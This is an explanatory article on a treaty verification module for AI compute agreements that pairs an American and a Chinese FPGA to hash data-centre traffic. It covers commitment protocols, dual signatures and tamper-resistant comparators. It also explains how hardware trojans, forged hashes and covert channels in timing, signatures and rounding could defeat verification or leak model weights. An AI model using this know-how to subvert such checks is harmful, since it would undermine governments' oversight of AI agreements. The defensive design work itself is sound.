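# Pairing American and Chinese FPGAs in one treaty verification module

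## Why a treaty module might carry chips from both sides

A treaty verification module is a small electronic device that would sit inside a data centre and produce evidence about what the computers there do. A foreign government would use that evidence to judge whether the data centre's owner is keeping to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). When the governments are rivals, neither wants to rely on a chip the other made. One answer is to build the module with one American and one Chinese chip, give both the same job, and accept a result only when their outputs match. The chips would be field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose logic the user sets after manufacture.

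The Prover is the state or company whose data centre is being examined, and the Verifier is the party that wants evidence of compliance. In a treaty between the United States and China, each state would be both. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after some years of serious work. One scheme they describe needs narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a jointly verified facility that can run checks without exposing secrets.

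The hardware might do something as simple as hashing network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device on the links between a data centre and the outside world that copies the passing traffic and computes a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string derived from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data, so it serves as a commitment that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The Verifier receives only the hashes, while the Prover stores the data. Later the Verifier picks some hashes, and the Prover must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers similar network taps deeper inside the cluster, between servers or even between individual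 AI chips.

Sampling makes this practical. If a fraction p of the records is false and the Verifier challenges k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance of detection, regardless of how much traffic the data centre handles. But the audit relies on the hashes, so if the device can record a hash of something other than the traffic that really passed, the Verifier will be checking the wrong data.

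### Two opposite fears

The Verifier fears forged evidence because the module stands in the Prover's building, on the Prover's cables, and perhaps contains the Prover's chips. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist who works on warhead inspection, described the nuclear version of this problem in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). He said a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The equivalent in a data centre is a module that works correctly until it receives a secret trigger, then commits to an innocent-looking record in place of the real one.

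The Prover, in turn, worries that the module could be used to spy on it or sabotage it. A tap on these links may pick up customers' requests and the model's answers in plain text, and a tap deeper in the cluster picks up more. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a tap could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The module must also send hashes to a foreign government, and small variations in the timing of those messages could carry stolen data.

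Arms-control engineers use separate terms for addressing the two fears. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz calls the inspecting side's work authentication, which means gaining confidence that the equipment reports true data and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance. The host's work is certification, which means gaining confidence that the equipment is safe to run and will not reveal secrets outside the agreement. In both cases, the task is to show that a device has the agreed functions and no others.

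If one side supplies the equipment, the other bears the burden of gaining confidence in it. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, notes that one party generally starts with more confidence in the equipment, and the other has to catch up before anyone can use it. Buying a standard commercial part doesn't avoid this problem. Under Brotz's rule, equipment counts as coming from whichever party last had sole control of it, so a part that the host buys in a shop and stores until the inspection counts as the host's.

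### What an FPGA changes

Unlike most chips, an FPGA leaves the factory without a fixed circuit. It is what *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* calls "a general sea of unprogrammed logic", a grid of small logic elements and switchable wiring. Engineers write a source design, which describes the circuit they want in a hardware description language. A toolchain, software that usually comes from the FPGA's vendor, turns the source design into a netlist (a list of components and their connections), fits the netlist to the grid of one particular chip model, and writes out a bitstream. Loading the bitstream onto the chip configures it as that circuit. One source design yields a different bitstream for each vendor's chip, so an American and a Chinese FPGA can carry the same logic on different silicon.

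Treaty engineers had reasons to favor FPGAs before AI agreements were being considered. In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) compared custom chips, FPGAs and general-purpose processors on cost and on extraneous functionality, meaning anything a part can do beyond its task. Extraneous functions are a concern because they can be used to hide something. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) chose an FPGA over a microprocessor to limit such functions, and also because both parties could vet one piece of hardware and reuse it for several kinds of measurement.

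FPGAs also make it much harder for the manufacturer to plan a trojan aimed at the hashing logic, provided the treaty parties buy from ordinary stock and load the bitstream afterwards. A trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip or design that makes it depart from its specification. A factory that produces a custom hashing chip can see from the layout which transistors to corrupt, but one that produces blank FPGAs for general sale does not know which of them will end up in a treaty module, or where on the grid the hashing logic will sit.

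A vendor could still sabotage an FPGA. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* treats the vendor's silicon and the user's design as separate problems, and says that protecting the silicon involves the same difficulties as protecting any custom chip. A trojan could sit in parts that every design must use, such as the circuitry that loads the bitstream or drives the output pins. The toolchain could also add something to the bitstream that is not in the source design. Even if the vendor doesn't know at first where its chips are going, it could easily guess once a treaty is in force, with its logic published and thousands of modules on order.

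### Why inspecting the chip does not settle it

The obvious response is to examine the module before installing it, but pictures and X-rays help much less with programmable logic than with a simple circuit board. The function of programmable logic depends on its configuration, which isn't visible.

Brotz's remedy is to compare each product of the device's development with the one before: the hardware description with the agreed requirements, the netlist with the description, and the bitstream with the netlist. An exact comparison checks a file against a trusted master copy and fails if a single bit differs, which leaves very little doubt. But somebody must first establish that the master copy is clean, and that takes a functional comparison, which checks that the bitstream does everything the netlist calls for and nothing else. Functional comparisons leave room for doubt even when they come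 out positive, and in many cases the tools for them are still being researched or do not exist. Hurd (2014) noted in *FPGA Authentication*, a student project at Sandia, that testing the programmed chip from outside is not an easy substitute.

Some of the gaps have partial fixes. Sandia National Laboratories' 2019 patent, *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification*, describes a small circuit inside the bitstream that stays synchronized with a partner circuit outside the chip, so that an observer can confirm in real time that the approved configuration is running. This helps against a swapped bitstream, but a trojan in the underlying silicon could leave the two circuits synchronized and go undetected.

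The outlook is worse for the silicon itself. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip from design through fabrication and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues list some of the attacks that survey covers: malicious circuit blocks licensed from third parties, substitution of the die inside its package, and trojans that alter only the chemical doping of transistors and so leave the visible layout unchanged. Nobody can patch these after installation. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the devices, overseeing their manufacture and tearing down a random sample, but call such measures challenging. Tearing down a chip destroys it, so teardowns provide evidence about the batch but cannot directly check the chip installed in the data centre.

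### What nuclear arms control found

Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for more than three decades. Inspectors can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead before it is dismantled, but the measurement would reveal the weapon's design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that processes the secret data and shows only pass or fail. Both sides must trust the instrument at the same time, because the host needs it to keep the design secret and the inspector needs it to report the correct result.

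Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed the prototypes and found that after about thirty years none had satisfied both parties. Most of the developers praised simplicity, but few achieved it. The system that American researchers built to support the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine them. Its successor ran an embedded version of Windows XP. Several designs contained FPGAs, but these did not remove the distrust. In an earlier prototype by Kütt and Glaser's group, the FPGA modules were open source, but the bitstream, processor and circuit board remained proprietary. Karpius and Williams, in *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, attributed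 part of the failure to the priorities of most earlier systems, which were designed mainly to automate the measurement and protect the host's secrets, with authentication only an afterthought.

Kütt and Glaser instead built an information barrier from a vintage Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, few enough for enthusiasts to have mapped every one. The design's age matters as much as its size, because it is hard to believe that someone in the 1970s hid a flaw in a home-computer chip to defeat a warhead inspection whose hardware and software nobody had yet specified. The prototype worked. In 150 measurements of a valid test object and 150 of an invalid one, the statistical scores of the two groups were clearly separated, and each measurement took only two or three minutes.

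This solution is too slow for a data centre. The Apple needs about 50 microseconds to register one radiation event, which limits it to below 20,000 events a second, whereas a single 100-gigabit network link carries millions of packets a second. Only modern hardware is fast enough to hash that traffic, and it has many places to hide things. An FPGA from ordinary stock has a weaker form of the 6502's advantage, because its maker did not know the application. But it was not made forty years in advance, and it has no transistor-level map.

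### The proposal of April 2025

If neither side can prove that a chip is free of hidden weaknesses, it may be enough for each side to trust a different chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sets out this idea for "guarantee processors", proposed security chips that would accompany AI chips and make verifiable claims about their use. Two of the three ways it considers to reach a design that rival states could accept are to scrutinise an existing design and to develop a new one together, with a stated reason for every choice. Scrutiny of an existing design could miss a deliberate weakness that looks like an innocent decision, and the report cites the long-running suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards.

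The remaining option is for states that can neither trust each other nor collaborate. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own processor to a common specification. All data passes through both processors, and the device could lock down if their outputs differ. The outputs would differ if the American chip had a trojan that forged a hash, or if the Chinese chip hid stolen data in its output. Each state therefore needs to trust only its own chip. Countries outside the two blocs could also accept the device if they believe the blocs are not colluding.

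Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure protecting the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They also acknowledge that the second chip adds cost, perhaps raising the security overhead from 5% to 10%. Their proposal is a few paragraphs of principle, and it leaves out of scope how the two processors would work together, which they called "somewhat complicated".

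Aarne and Petrie wrote about security processors in general and did not mention FPGAs in this context. A pair of FPGAs is one way to carry out their idea. In their version, each bloc designs a whole chip for the purpose. With FPGAs, each bloc contributes a general-purpose blank chip and a toolchain, and both chips can run logic from a single source design that the two states have read line by line. This is quicker than developing two new chips, but it makes the two halves of the module less independent than Aarne and Petrie had in mind, unless each side writes its own source design. Hashing suits the arrangement because two correct hashing circuits fed the same bits must agree exactly, so the states don't have to negotiate a tolerance, as they must for an information barrier, where two radiation detectors never give quite the same reading.

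None of these works reports that a paired American and Chinese module has been built or funded, and the closest ones each lack an essential part. Sandia and the Atomic Weapons Establishment have worked together on authenticating FPGAs, but they are laboratories of two allied states. The information barrier that Brotz and colleagues described in 2023 was one American laboratory's project and was still under development. Cankaya and colleagues propose FPGAs for their hashing device, in a layout that needs no shared trusted processor. So far they have run only a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, and they expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend a publicly backed research programme on verification hardware, but they report no funding for it.

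## How the two chips process the same evidence

The simplest useful job for a paired module is to hash the traffic on one network link. Both FPGAs receive a copy of the traffic, divide it into the same blocks and hash each block. The closest published description is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. The draft recommends building network taps from several very simple devices with different supply chains, which would compute the same hashes and cross-check them. In the earlier gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, the Verifier relies on one hashing processor, and the Prover checks the outgoing hashes against its own copy of the traffic. A paired module makes a similar check before a hash leaves.

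### Following one block through the module

Suppose the module sits on a link of 100 gigabits per second, which *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya and colleagues, calls typical for the edge of a data centre. The paper estimates that 256 AI chips serving a chatbot send out about 0.77 gigabits per second. At that rate, the link could carry the output of roughly 33,000 chips.

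An optical splitter copies the traffic by sending half the light to the American FPGA and half to the Chinese one. It consists of glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It contains no electronics, so inspectors from both states can check it under a microscope.

Halving the light should be harmless at the edge, where the gateway receives the traffic and sends it out again at full strength. It could be a problem on the faster links inside a cluster, where a tap can take only 5 or 10% of the light without disturbing the link. By the figures in Cankaya's note on taps, a tap that takes 10% from a 400-gigabit link delivers −10 to −7 dBm (a logarithmic measure of optical power), and a good simple receiver needs about −9.7 dBm. Splitting that light again for the second chip would weaken it by another 3 dB, leaving even the strongest signal slightly too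 weak. Both chips would therefore need more sensitive receivers or an amplifier.

Each FPGA turns the light it receives into bits and finds the Ethernet frames, the small packages in which the link carries data. Simple circuits read the addressing headers to locate the contents of each frame. They then discard the headers because data centres rarely store them, and the Prover cannot reproduce a hash if it has lost any value that went into it. The circuits do not interpret the contents, so they handle a chatbot's answer and a file download in the same way.

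The chip collects the contents of 150 frames into a block and runs the block through SHA3-256, a published standard hash function that turns a message of any length into 256 bits. The figure of 150 comes from an example by Cankaya and colleagues. The table shows how many hashes the two chips must agree on. The counts would be a little lower if they accounted for the headers and the gaps between frames.

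| | Frames of 200 bytes | Frames of 1,500 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 62.5 million | 8.3 million |
| Data in one block | 30,000 bytes | 225,000 bytes |
| Time to fill a block | 2.4 microseconds | 18 microseconds |
| Hashes per second from each chip | about 417,000 | about 56,000 |
| Hash output from each chip | 107 megabits per second | 14 megabits per second |

The small frames are the harder case. They match the traffic of a chatbot that sends each token (a word or part of a word) in its own frame.

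The block size has to balance storage against recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing every frame separately in a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. A single hash for a month of traffic would take almost no storage, but the Prover would have to recompute a month of work to answer one challenge.

Small blocks are also easy to guess. If a frame holds one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 in a standard wrapper, the Verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. This quickly becomes infeasible as sequences get longer. A specialised chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second for a month could try every sequence of just under four tokens, or about seven if only 1,000 tokens are likely at each position. Blocks of 100 frames prevent this guessing even with one token per frame.

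A block can begin or end partway through a message. Suppose one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first block contains the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 tokens fall into the next block. The Prover must record which answers each hash covers so it can supply the right data when the Verifier challenges that hash.

One SHA3-256 circuit cannot keep up with the link. Cankaya and colleagues report a speed of about 34 gigabits per second for a circuit on the Virtex-7, an older American FPGA. At that speed a 30,000-byte block takes 7.1 microseconds, and a new block arrives every 2.4 microseconds. Each block must be processed in order, so several circuits cannot split one block, but they can take turns processing whole blocks. Three circuits just keep pace, and a fourth gives some margin. Twelve would handle about 410 gigabits per second and use roughly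 13% of the logic on a mid-range American part. If the other vendor's circuits ran at half the speed, that chip would need six to keep pace.

Each chip labels its finished hash with the block's number and holds it until the comparator has the other chip's hash for the same block. If the two match, both chips sign the result, and the module sends it to the Verifier on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries no information.

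### What makes the hashes identical

The logic has to give exactly the same bits on both chips every time. Each chip produces 417,000 hashes a second, or 36 billion a day. If harmless differences between the chips caused a mismatch in only one hash in a billion, the module would raise 36 false alarms a day.

The two chips can compute the same hash from the same evidence because every operation in hashing has one correct answer. SHA3-256 holds 1,600 bits of internal state, mixes in 1,088 bits of the message at a time, and scrambles the state in 24 rounds after each addition. The scrambling only moves bits around and applies simple logical operations such as XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. For example, any correct SHA3-256 circuit gives an empty message a hash that begins a7ffc6f8.

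The chips must also agree on which bytes make up a block. The rule might be to start the message with the block number, then add each frame's contents, preceded by their length. It would also have to cover the padding that Ethernet adds to very short frames, or one chip might hash the padding and the other discard it.

Neither chip can use its own clock to decide where a block ends. Cankaya and colleagues allow a block to be a packet, a group of packets or a time window. If each chip timed the windows with its own clock, the two would sometimes put a frame that arrives near a boundary into different blocks.

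Counting frames avoids this, but it is fragile. Each chip receives its light separately, so noise may damage a frame on only one of them. Ethernet's checksum will normally reveal the damage, but if that chip drops the frame, it will complete its block with the first frame of the next block, and every later hash will differ from the other chip's. To prevent this, the gateway could insert numbered marker frames before the traffic reaches the splitter. Each chip would close its block at the marker, so a lost frame would spoil only that block's hash. Markers could also close a block when traffic is too light to fill it, without either chip having to time the wait.

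Timestamps cause similar trouble, because two clocks never agree to the last nanosecond. In the note on taps, Cankaya has the tap attach a time to each hash. In the later system overview, the Prover and the Verifier each record when a hash arrives instead. Cankaya made this change because nobody can check the last digits of a timestamp, so a sabotaged tap could hide stolen data in them. The change also helps a paired module by removing a value on which the chips would disagree.

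At start-up, the two chips take different times to load their bitstreams, and a one-millisecond difference amounts to 62,500 small frames. Both chips should therefore ignore all traffic until an agreed starting marker arrives, then begin at block zero with a specified starting value in every counter and memory cell that affects the hash.

After that, the chips can run at different speeds. The faster one stores its hashes in a buffer until the slower one catches up. This takes little memory, since a lag of one millisecond means storing 417 hashes, or about 13 kilobytes. But each chip must handle the full line rate on average, or the backlog will grow until the buffer overflows.

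### Why floating-point results are harder to match

A treaty might also require the module to repeat part of an AI model's calculation. Most of these calculations use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

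AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel. The order of addition depends on the chip model, the software, how the work is split across chips, and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Two FPGAs could produce different results for similar reasons, particularly if their built-in arithmetic blocks round at different points.

The comparator could accept small differences, but then a sabotaged chip could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that when a Verifier checks a model's output by approximate recomputation, which tolerates such differences, about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token can get through even with a good checking method. In a cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this could add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days if the attacker controls all the outputs.

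Two machines can agree exactly if they add in the same order and round in the same way. The system overview cites Verde, a system that got identical results from several models of Nvidia processor by fixing the order of operations. Cankaya has also written software that reproduces the rounding in one small language model. This evidence comes from graphics processors and ordinary computers, not FPGAs. An engineer could fix the order in an FPGA's source design and build the arithmetic from ordinary logic, but this would take much more space on the chip than hashing. Cankaya's overview leaves recomputation to separate, isolated machines and keeps the taps simple.

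### Random numbers that both chips can accept

Some jobs need random numbers, and if each chip generated its own, their outputs would almost never match. For instance, the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues overwrites certain header fields with random values so that the Prover can't hide messages in them. Predictable values would also prevent this, but they would make connections easier to hijack. If one chip supplied all the numbers, its maker could choose them in advance. The module must therefore give both chips the same random numbers without letting either chip control them.

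Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this problem for an imaginary divorced couple who want to settle by telephone who gets the car. One of them picks a number and sends a scrambled form of it, the other guesses whether it is even or odd, and only then does the first reveal the number. Cankaya and colleagues have both sides commit to a value. To draw a number from 0 to 15, the two FPGAs could proceed like this:

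1. The American chip draws 11, which is 1011 in binary. It hashes this number together with the label "American" and a long random string, and sends the hash.
2. The Chinese chip draws 6, or 0110. It hashes this with the label "Chinese" and its own random string, and sends the hash.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each chip reveals its number and its string.
4. Each chip recomputes the other's hash. If the hash does not match, the other chip has changed its number and the draw fails.
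5. Both chips combine the numbers with XOR, bit by bit: 1011 and 0110 give 1101, which is 13.

Neither chip can control the result. For any number the Chinese chip has committed to, each of the sixteen possible American numbers gives a different result. If the American chip draws its number fairly, all sixteen results are equally likely, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Without the commitments, the chip that answered second could receive 1011, send 1011 back and force the result to 0000.

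The random strings and labels prevent simpler tricks. Each chip chooses from only sixteen numbers, so without the long string, either chip could hash all sixteen and work out the other's choice. Without the labels, the Chinese chip could copy the American hash and send it back as its own commitment. After the American chip revealed its number and string, the Chinese chip could repeat both, and the result would again be 0000.

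The protocol still has a weakness, because the chip that reveals its number last can work out the result before the other chip. If its maker wanted even numbers, it could program the chip to reveal its number when the result was even and fake a breakdown when it was odd. Allowing one retry would then raise the chance of an even number from 1/2 to 3/4. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, proves a similar protocol fair only on the condition that nobody stops early. Blum dealt with early stopping by having a judge force the parties to finish.

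A paired module could treat a missing number as a fault and not retry automatically. Drawing the numbers in advance also helps. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the devices prepare numbers in bulk and use them strictly in order. This avoids delaying the traffic, and a sabotaged chip would usually have to spoil a draw before it had seen the connection that would use the number.

### Two signatures on one result

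The module has to sign its hashes so that the Verifier can tell them from forgeries inserted further along the cable. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Each FPGA should have its own private key, because either chip could sign alone if they shared one. But two keys give two different signatures for the same hash, so the comparator has to compare the hashes before the chips sign them.

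Once the comparator reports a match, each chip signs a record containing the module's number, the block's number and the hash it computed. The Verifier accepts the record only if both signatures are valid and cover the same hash. Suppose China is the Prover and has obtained the Chinese chip's key from the manufacturer. It can put a valid Chinese signature on a false hash, but it cannot produce the American signature without the American chip's key. If the United States is the Prover, it would likewise need the Chinese chip's key.

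Double signatures also limit the damage from a faulty or sabotaged comparator. If it reports a match when the hashes differ, each chip will sign its own hash, and the Verifier will receive signatures on two different records.

Signatures can leak data. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same key can produce many valid signatures for one record. A sabotaged chip could choose among them to send stolen information to the Verifier, and the Prover would see only valid signatures. The states could prevent this with a scheme that allows only one valid signature per record, such as RSA with fixed padding.

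Signing 417,000 records a second would take a lot of hardware, so the chips could sign them in batches. A standard method is the Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. One second of traffic would need a tree with 19 levels, and each chip would sign only the root. To show that a particular hash belongs to the tree, the module or the Prover would supply 19 other hashes (608 bytes). Cankaya suggests signing such roots as a defence against a Prover that drops hashes before they reach the Verifier. The system overview does not specify how much traffic each hash and signature should cover.

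Another way to require both chips is to split a single key between them. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built a device called Myst that does this with 120 commercial security chips (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017). When a group of chips creates a key, each one draws a secret share and computes a public value from it. The chips exchange hashes of their public values before revealing them, as in the coin flip, so no chip can choose its share after seeing the others' values. The secret stays safe if at least one chip is honest. Splitting the key added less than 1% to the computation needed for signing. With a split key, the Verifier has only one signature to check, but the two chips must cooperate to produce it. Separate keys are simpler for a treaty module and let each state replace its own key without changing the other's.

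### Turning one source design into two bitstreams

The two states can write most of the source design once and run it through both vendors' toolchains. Both kinds of FPGA build their logic from look-up tables, small memories that store the correct output for every combination of inputs. One step of SHA-3, for example, computes each new bit from three old ones, so it needs a table with eight entries. One vendor's tables may accept four inputs and the other's six, so the two toolchains will divide the logic among them differently. The resulting bitstreams will look unrelated, but both circuits should give the same output for all eight input combinations.

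The two chips can share the logic that reads headers, forms data blocks, computes SHA3-256 and numbers the results. Engineers have to rewrite the parts that use each vendor's built-in hardware blocks. They usually put these parts in a thin outer layer called a wrapper, which gives the shared logic the same connections on either chip.

Memory is the easiest of these blocks to replace, but it can cause rare mismatches. FPGAs contain many small memories, and their sizes vary between vendors. Their behaviour also varies when a circuit reads and writes the same cell at the same time. One memory may return the old value, another may return the new one, and a third may guarantee neither. The shared logic should never read and write the same cell at the same time, and it should not assume that memories start filled with zeros.

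Transceivers, which recover bits from the incoming signal, take more work. Much of their behaviour is analogue, and each vendor supplies its own settings and support logic, often in a form that customers cannot read. The two transceivers may deliver bits in groups of different widths or start a group at a different point in the stream, so the wrapper has to realign them to give the shared logic the same bytes in the same order. Error correction also happens at this stage, and both chips must apply the same rule for discarding damaged frames.

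Clock managers generate the pulses that drive the logic, and the available speeds depend on the chip. To carry 100 gigabits per second, a circuit with 200 million clock pulses a second has to process 512 bits on each pulse. At 100 million pulses a second, it has to process 1,024 bits, which takes more logic. The number of bits per pulse can be a setting in the source design. The hash doesn't change, because it depends on the order of the bits and not on how many the chip processes at once.

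Engineers can test the two versions with published SHA3-256 examples, then feed recorded traffic to both chips and compare the hashes with those from an ordinary computer. The recordings should include damaged frames, very short frames and interrupted start-ups, since the wrappers are most likely to differ in how they handle these. Such tests can find accidental porting mistakes but cannot rule out a weakness that both versions inherited from the source design.

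How long the port would take is uncertain. Cankaya considers high-speed SHA-3 hashing on FPGAs mostly solved as a research problem but knows of no commercial product that does it. The gateway's header rewriter is less mature. The most advanced version Cankaya knows of runs on a programmable network switch, and nobody has yet built one directly in FPGA logic.

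## Comparing the two outputs and handling a disagreement

The comparator decides whether a hash may leave the module, so a state that controls it can undo much of the benefit of having two chips. It could block good evidence by reporting a mismatch when the hashes agree. It could also report a match when they differ. The Verifier can still tell from the two signatures that something is wrong, but only after the false hash has left the building, and its 256 bits could contain stolen data.

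### Building a comparator both states can accept

The simplest comparator is a handful of logic gates on a circuit board. Each FPGA sends its hash one bit at a time to an XOR gate, which outputs a 1 when the two bits differ. A latch, a one-bit memory, keeps any 1 until the end of the hash. If the latch still holds 0 after 256 bits, a final gate releases the hash. Ordinary logic parts can handle the 107 megabits per second that each chip produces. The largest part is the register that stores the hash during the check. Its 256 memory cells use about 20 transistors each, or roughly 5,000 in total, not many more than the 4,237 in the Apple IIe's processor.

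Both states can inspect a comparison circuit this small. They can buy the parts in bulk, choose some at random, open them in a laboratory and photograph every transistor. They can also test all four input combinations of the XOR gate. They still have to trust that the installed parts match the ones they opened, and that nobody has added a wire that bypasses the last gate. Nuclear information barriers have long failed to satisfy both sides, which is a reason to keep the circuit this small.

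A broken comparator could go unnoticed for years. If the latch sticks at 0, every hash gets through, and the hashes match so nearly always that nobody would see the difference. A self-checking comparator makes such breakdowns visible. The Chinese chip sends its hash inverted, with a 0 for every 1, so two equal hashes form 256 pairs of opposite bits. A cell of six gates takes two of these pairs, (a, a′) and (b, b′), and merges them into one pair, (z, z′):

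z = (a AND b) OR (a′ AND b′)

z′ = (a AND b′) OR (a′ AND b)

Each cell takes two pairs of bits and outputs one pair, whose bits are opposite if both input pairs have opposite bits and equal otherwise. A tree of 255 cells reduces the 256 pairs to one, which is 01 or 10 for a match and 00 or 11 for a mismatch. A gate stuck at 0 or 1 will also produce 00 or 11 once an input exposes the fault. Because hashes look random, every cell receives all its normal inputs within a millisecond.

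This protects against accidents but does little against sabotage, since a malicious circuit could output 01 regardless of the hashes. The states would therefore have to inspect about 1,500 gates, as well as the part that turns the final pair into a decision to release or block. They could also have the two chips deliberately send different hashes at unpredictable times to check that the comparator blocks them.

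Alternatively, each state can supply its own comparator, which controls its own switch on the outgoing line. A hash can leave only while both switches are closed. Neither state then has to trust the other's comparator, which can at worst stop the module, provided it can only open and close its switch, not put a signal on the line. Both states still have to trust the wiring, because each comparator must receive the real hashes and no path may bypass either switch. They can check the wiring by tracing the cables and X-raying the circuit board.

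TrustGuard, a research design described in Cankaya's system overview, is a precedent for a small gatekeeper of this kind. In TrustGuard, a device called a sentry holds back a computer's output until it has checked the computation. The researchers prototyped the sentry on an FPGA in 3,543 lines of hardware description code. The sentry repeats arithmetic and checks memory, so a device that only compares hashes should be much smaller.

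### Giving both states the same light

The fourth approach avoids a shared electronic comparator. Each FPGA sends its hashes out on its own optical fibre, and a passive splitter on each fibre sends part of the light to an American receiver and part to a Chinese one. Each state then has both hashes and can compare them on equipment it made itself. Cankaya calls this general approach "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

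The optical parts and the routing of the fibres are the only things both states have to trust. The splitters could be made from fused fibres or etched into a small glass chip, and neither kind contains electronics. If examining them under a microscope isn't enough, Cankaya's overview suggests making the optical parts hot-swappable, so that an inspector can take any of them to a laboratory at short notice.

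Light must also travel in only one direction, or one state's receiver could send signals back into the module. An optical isolator blocks returning light, but only at the wavelengths it was designed for. Cankaya therefore suggests building the receiving device without a laser and the sending device without a light detector. Another splitter can monitor the blocked direction, where no signal should ever appear.

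To hold back a bad hash, the Prover needs an active device on the outgoing link, because a splitter can only copy the hash. In the gateway by Cankaya and colleagues, the hashes pass through a re-timer that the Prover controls. The re-timer converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends that signal out as new light, which removes any message that a sabotaged transmitter has hidden in the light itself, such as in its wavelength. In a paired module, the re-timer could also hold each hash until the Prover's equipment had compared the hashes from the two FPGAs.

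But the re-timer could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the re-timer's output back to the Verifier's equipment, which checks it against the original. Each state's receivers contain complicated electronics, but only that state has to trust them.

The Verifier's equipment stands in the Prover's building, so it needs a way to report a problem to the Verifier's government. Cankaya's overview lists a secure alarm channel as an open research question. Sending numbered hashes on a fixed schedule provides a crude alarm, because the Verifier would notice a gap even if the Prover cut the cable, but the Verifier couldn't tell from the gap alone what had caused it.

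For a module that only hashes traffic, splitters seem the best choice because they leave the least for both states to trust. A gate-level comparator would still be useful as a backup inside the module, especially if the Prover wants to stop a bad hash before it reaches any of the Verifier's equipment.

### One enclosure inside the other

Whichever comparator the states chose, somebody with a few minutes alone in the building could move a fibre or solder a wire across a switch. The nested enclosures that Aarne and Petrie suggest would make this much harder.

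Suppose the module is in a Chinese data centre, with an American enclosure inside a Chinese one. Chinese technicians may know how to open their own box without leaving a trace, but they would still have to get through the American one, which might erase the chips' signing keys if they cut into it. The Chinese box would likewise stop an American agent who wanted to add a transmitter.

Each enclosure could hide something, such as an antenna, so both states would have to examine the empty boxes before assembly. Power and fibre must pass through both walls, and these openings need particular care. Both states would also have to take part in repairs. In this example, American inspectors could not reach their own box until the Chinese side had opened the outer one, so China could delay an inspection.

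Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that physical protection is a less established science than cryptography, and that subtle weaknesses in physical protection may be harder to spot. They think the blocs may have to develop new tamper protection together. This would be awkward, because the arrangement is meant for states that struggle to collaborate. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for equipment the other uses, which would give both a reason to build them well.

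Cankaya does not expect any enclosure to give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future. The system described in the overview therefore also relies on cameras, sensors, guards and random inspections. The enclosures may then only need to delay an intruder long enough for someone to notice.

### Two chips or three

Under the two-out-of-two rule, the module releases a result only when both chips give it. With a third chip from another supplier, the module could use a two-out-of-three rule and release any result that at least two chips give. The table compares the possible outcomes under each rule.

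| Chips giving a false result | Two-out-of-two | Two-out-of-three |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct result released | Correct result released |
| One | Nothing released | Correct result released; the odd chip stands out |
| Two, with the same false result | False result released | False result released; the correct chip looks faulty |
| Two, with different false results | Nothing released | Nothing released |

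Both rules fail when two chips give the same false result, but they differ in who would have to collude to cause this. With two chips, a forgery needs both the American and the Chinese chip, so each state can rely on its own chip. A third chip removes this protection. If China is the Prover, it could forge evidence with the Chinese chip and the third one, and the American chip would look broken because its correct hash disagrees with the other two. Both sides would therefore have a reason to bribe, coerce or infiltrate the third supplier.

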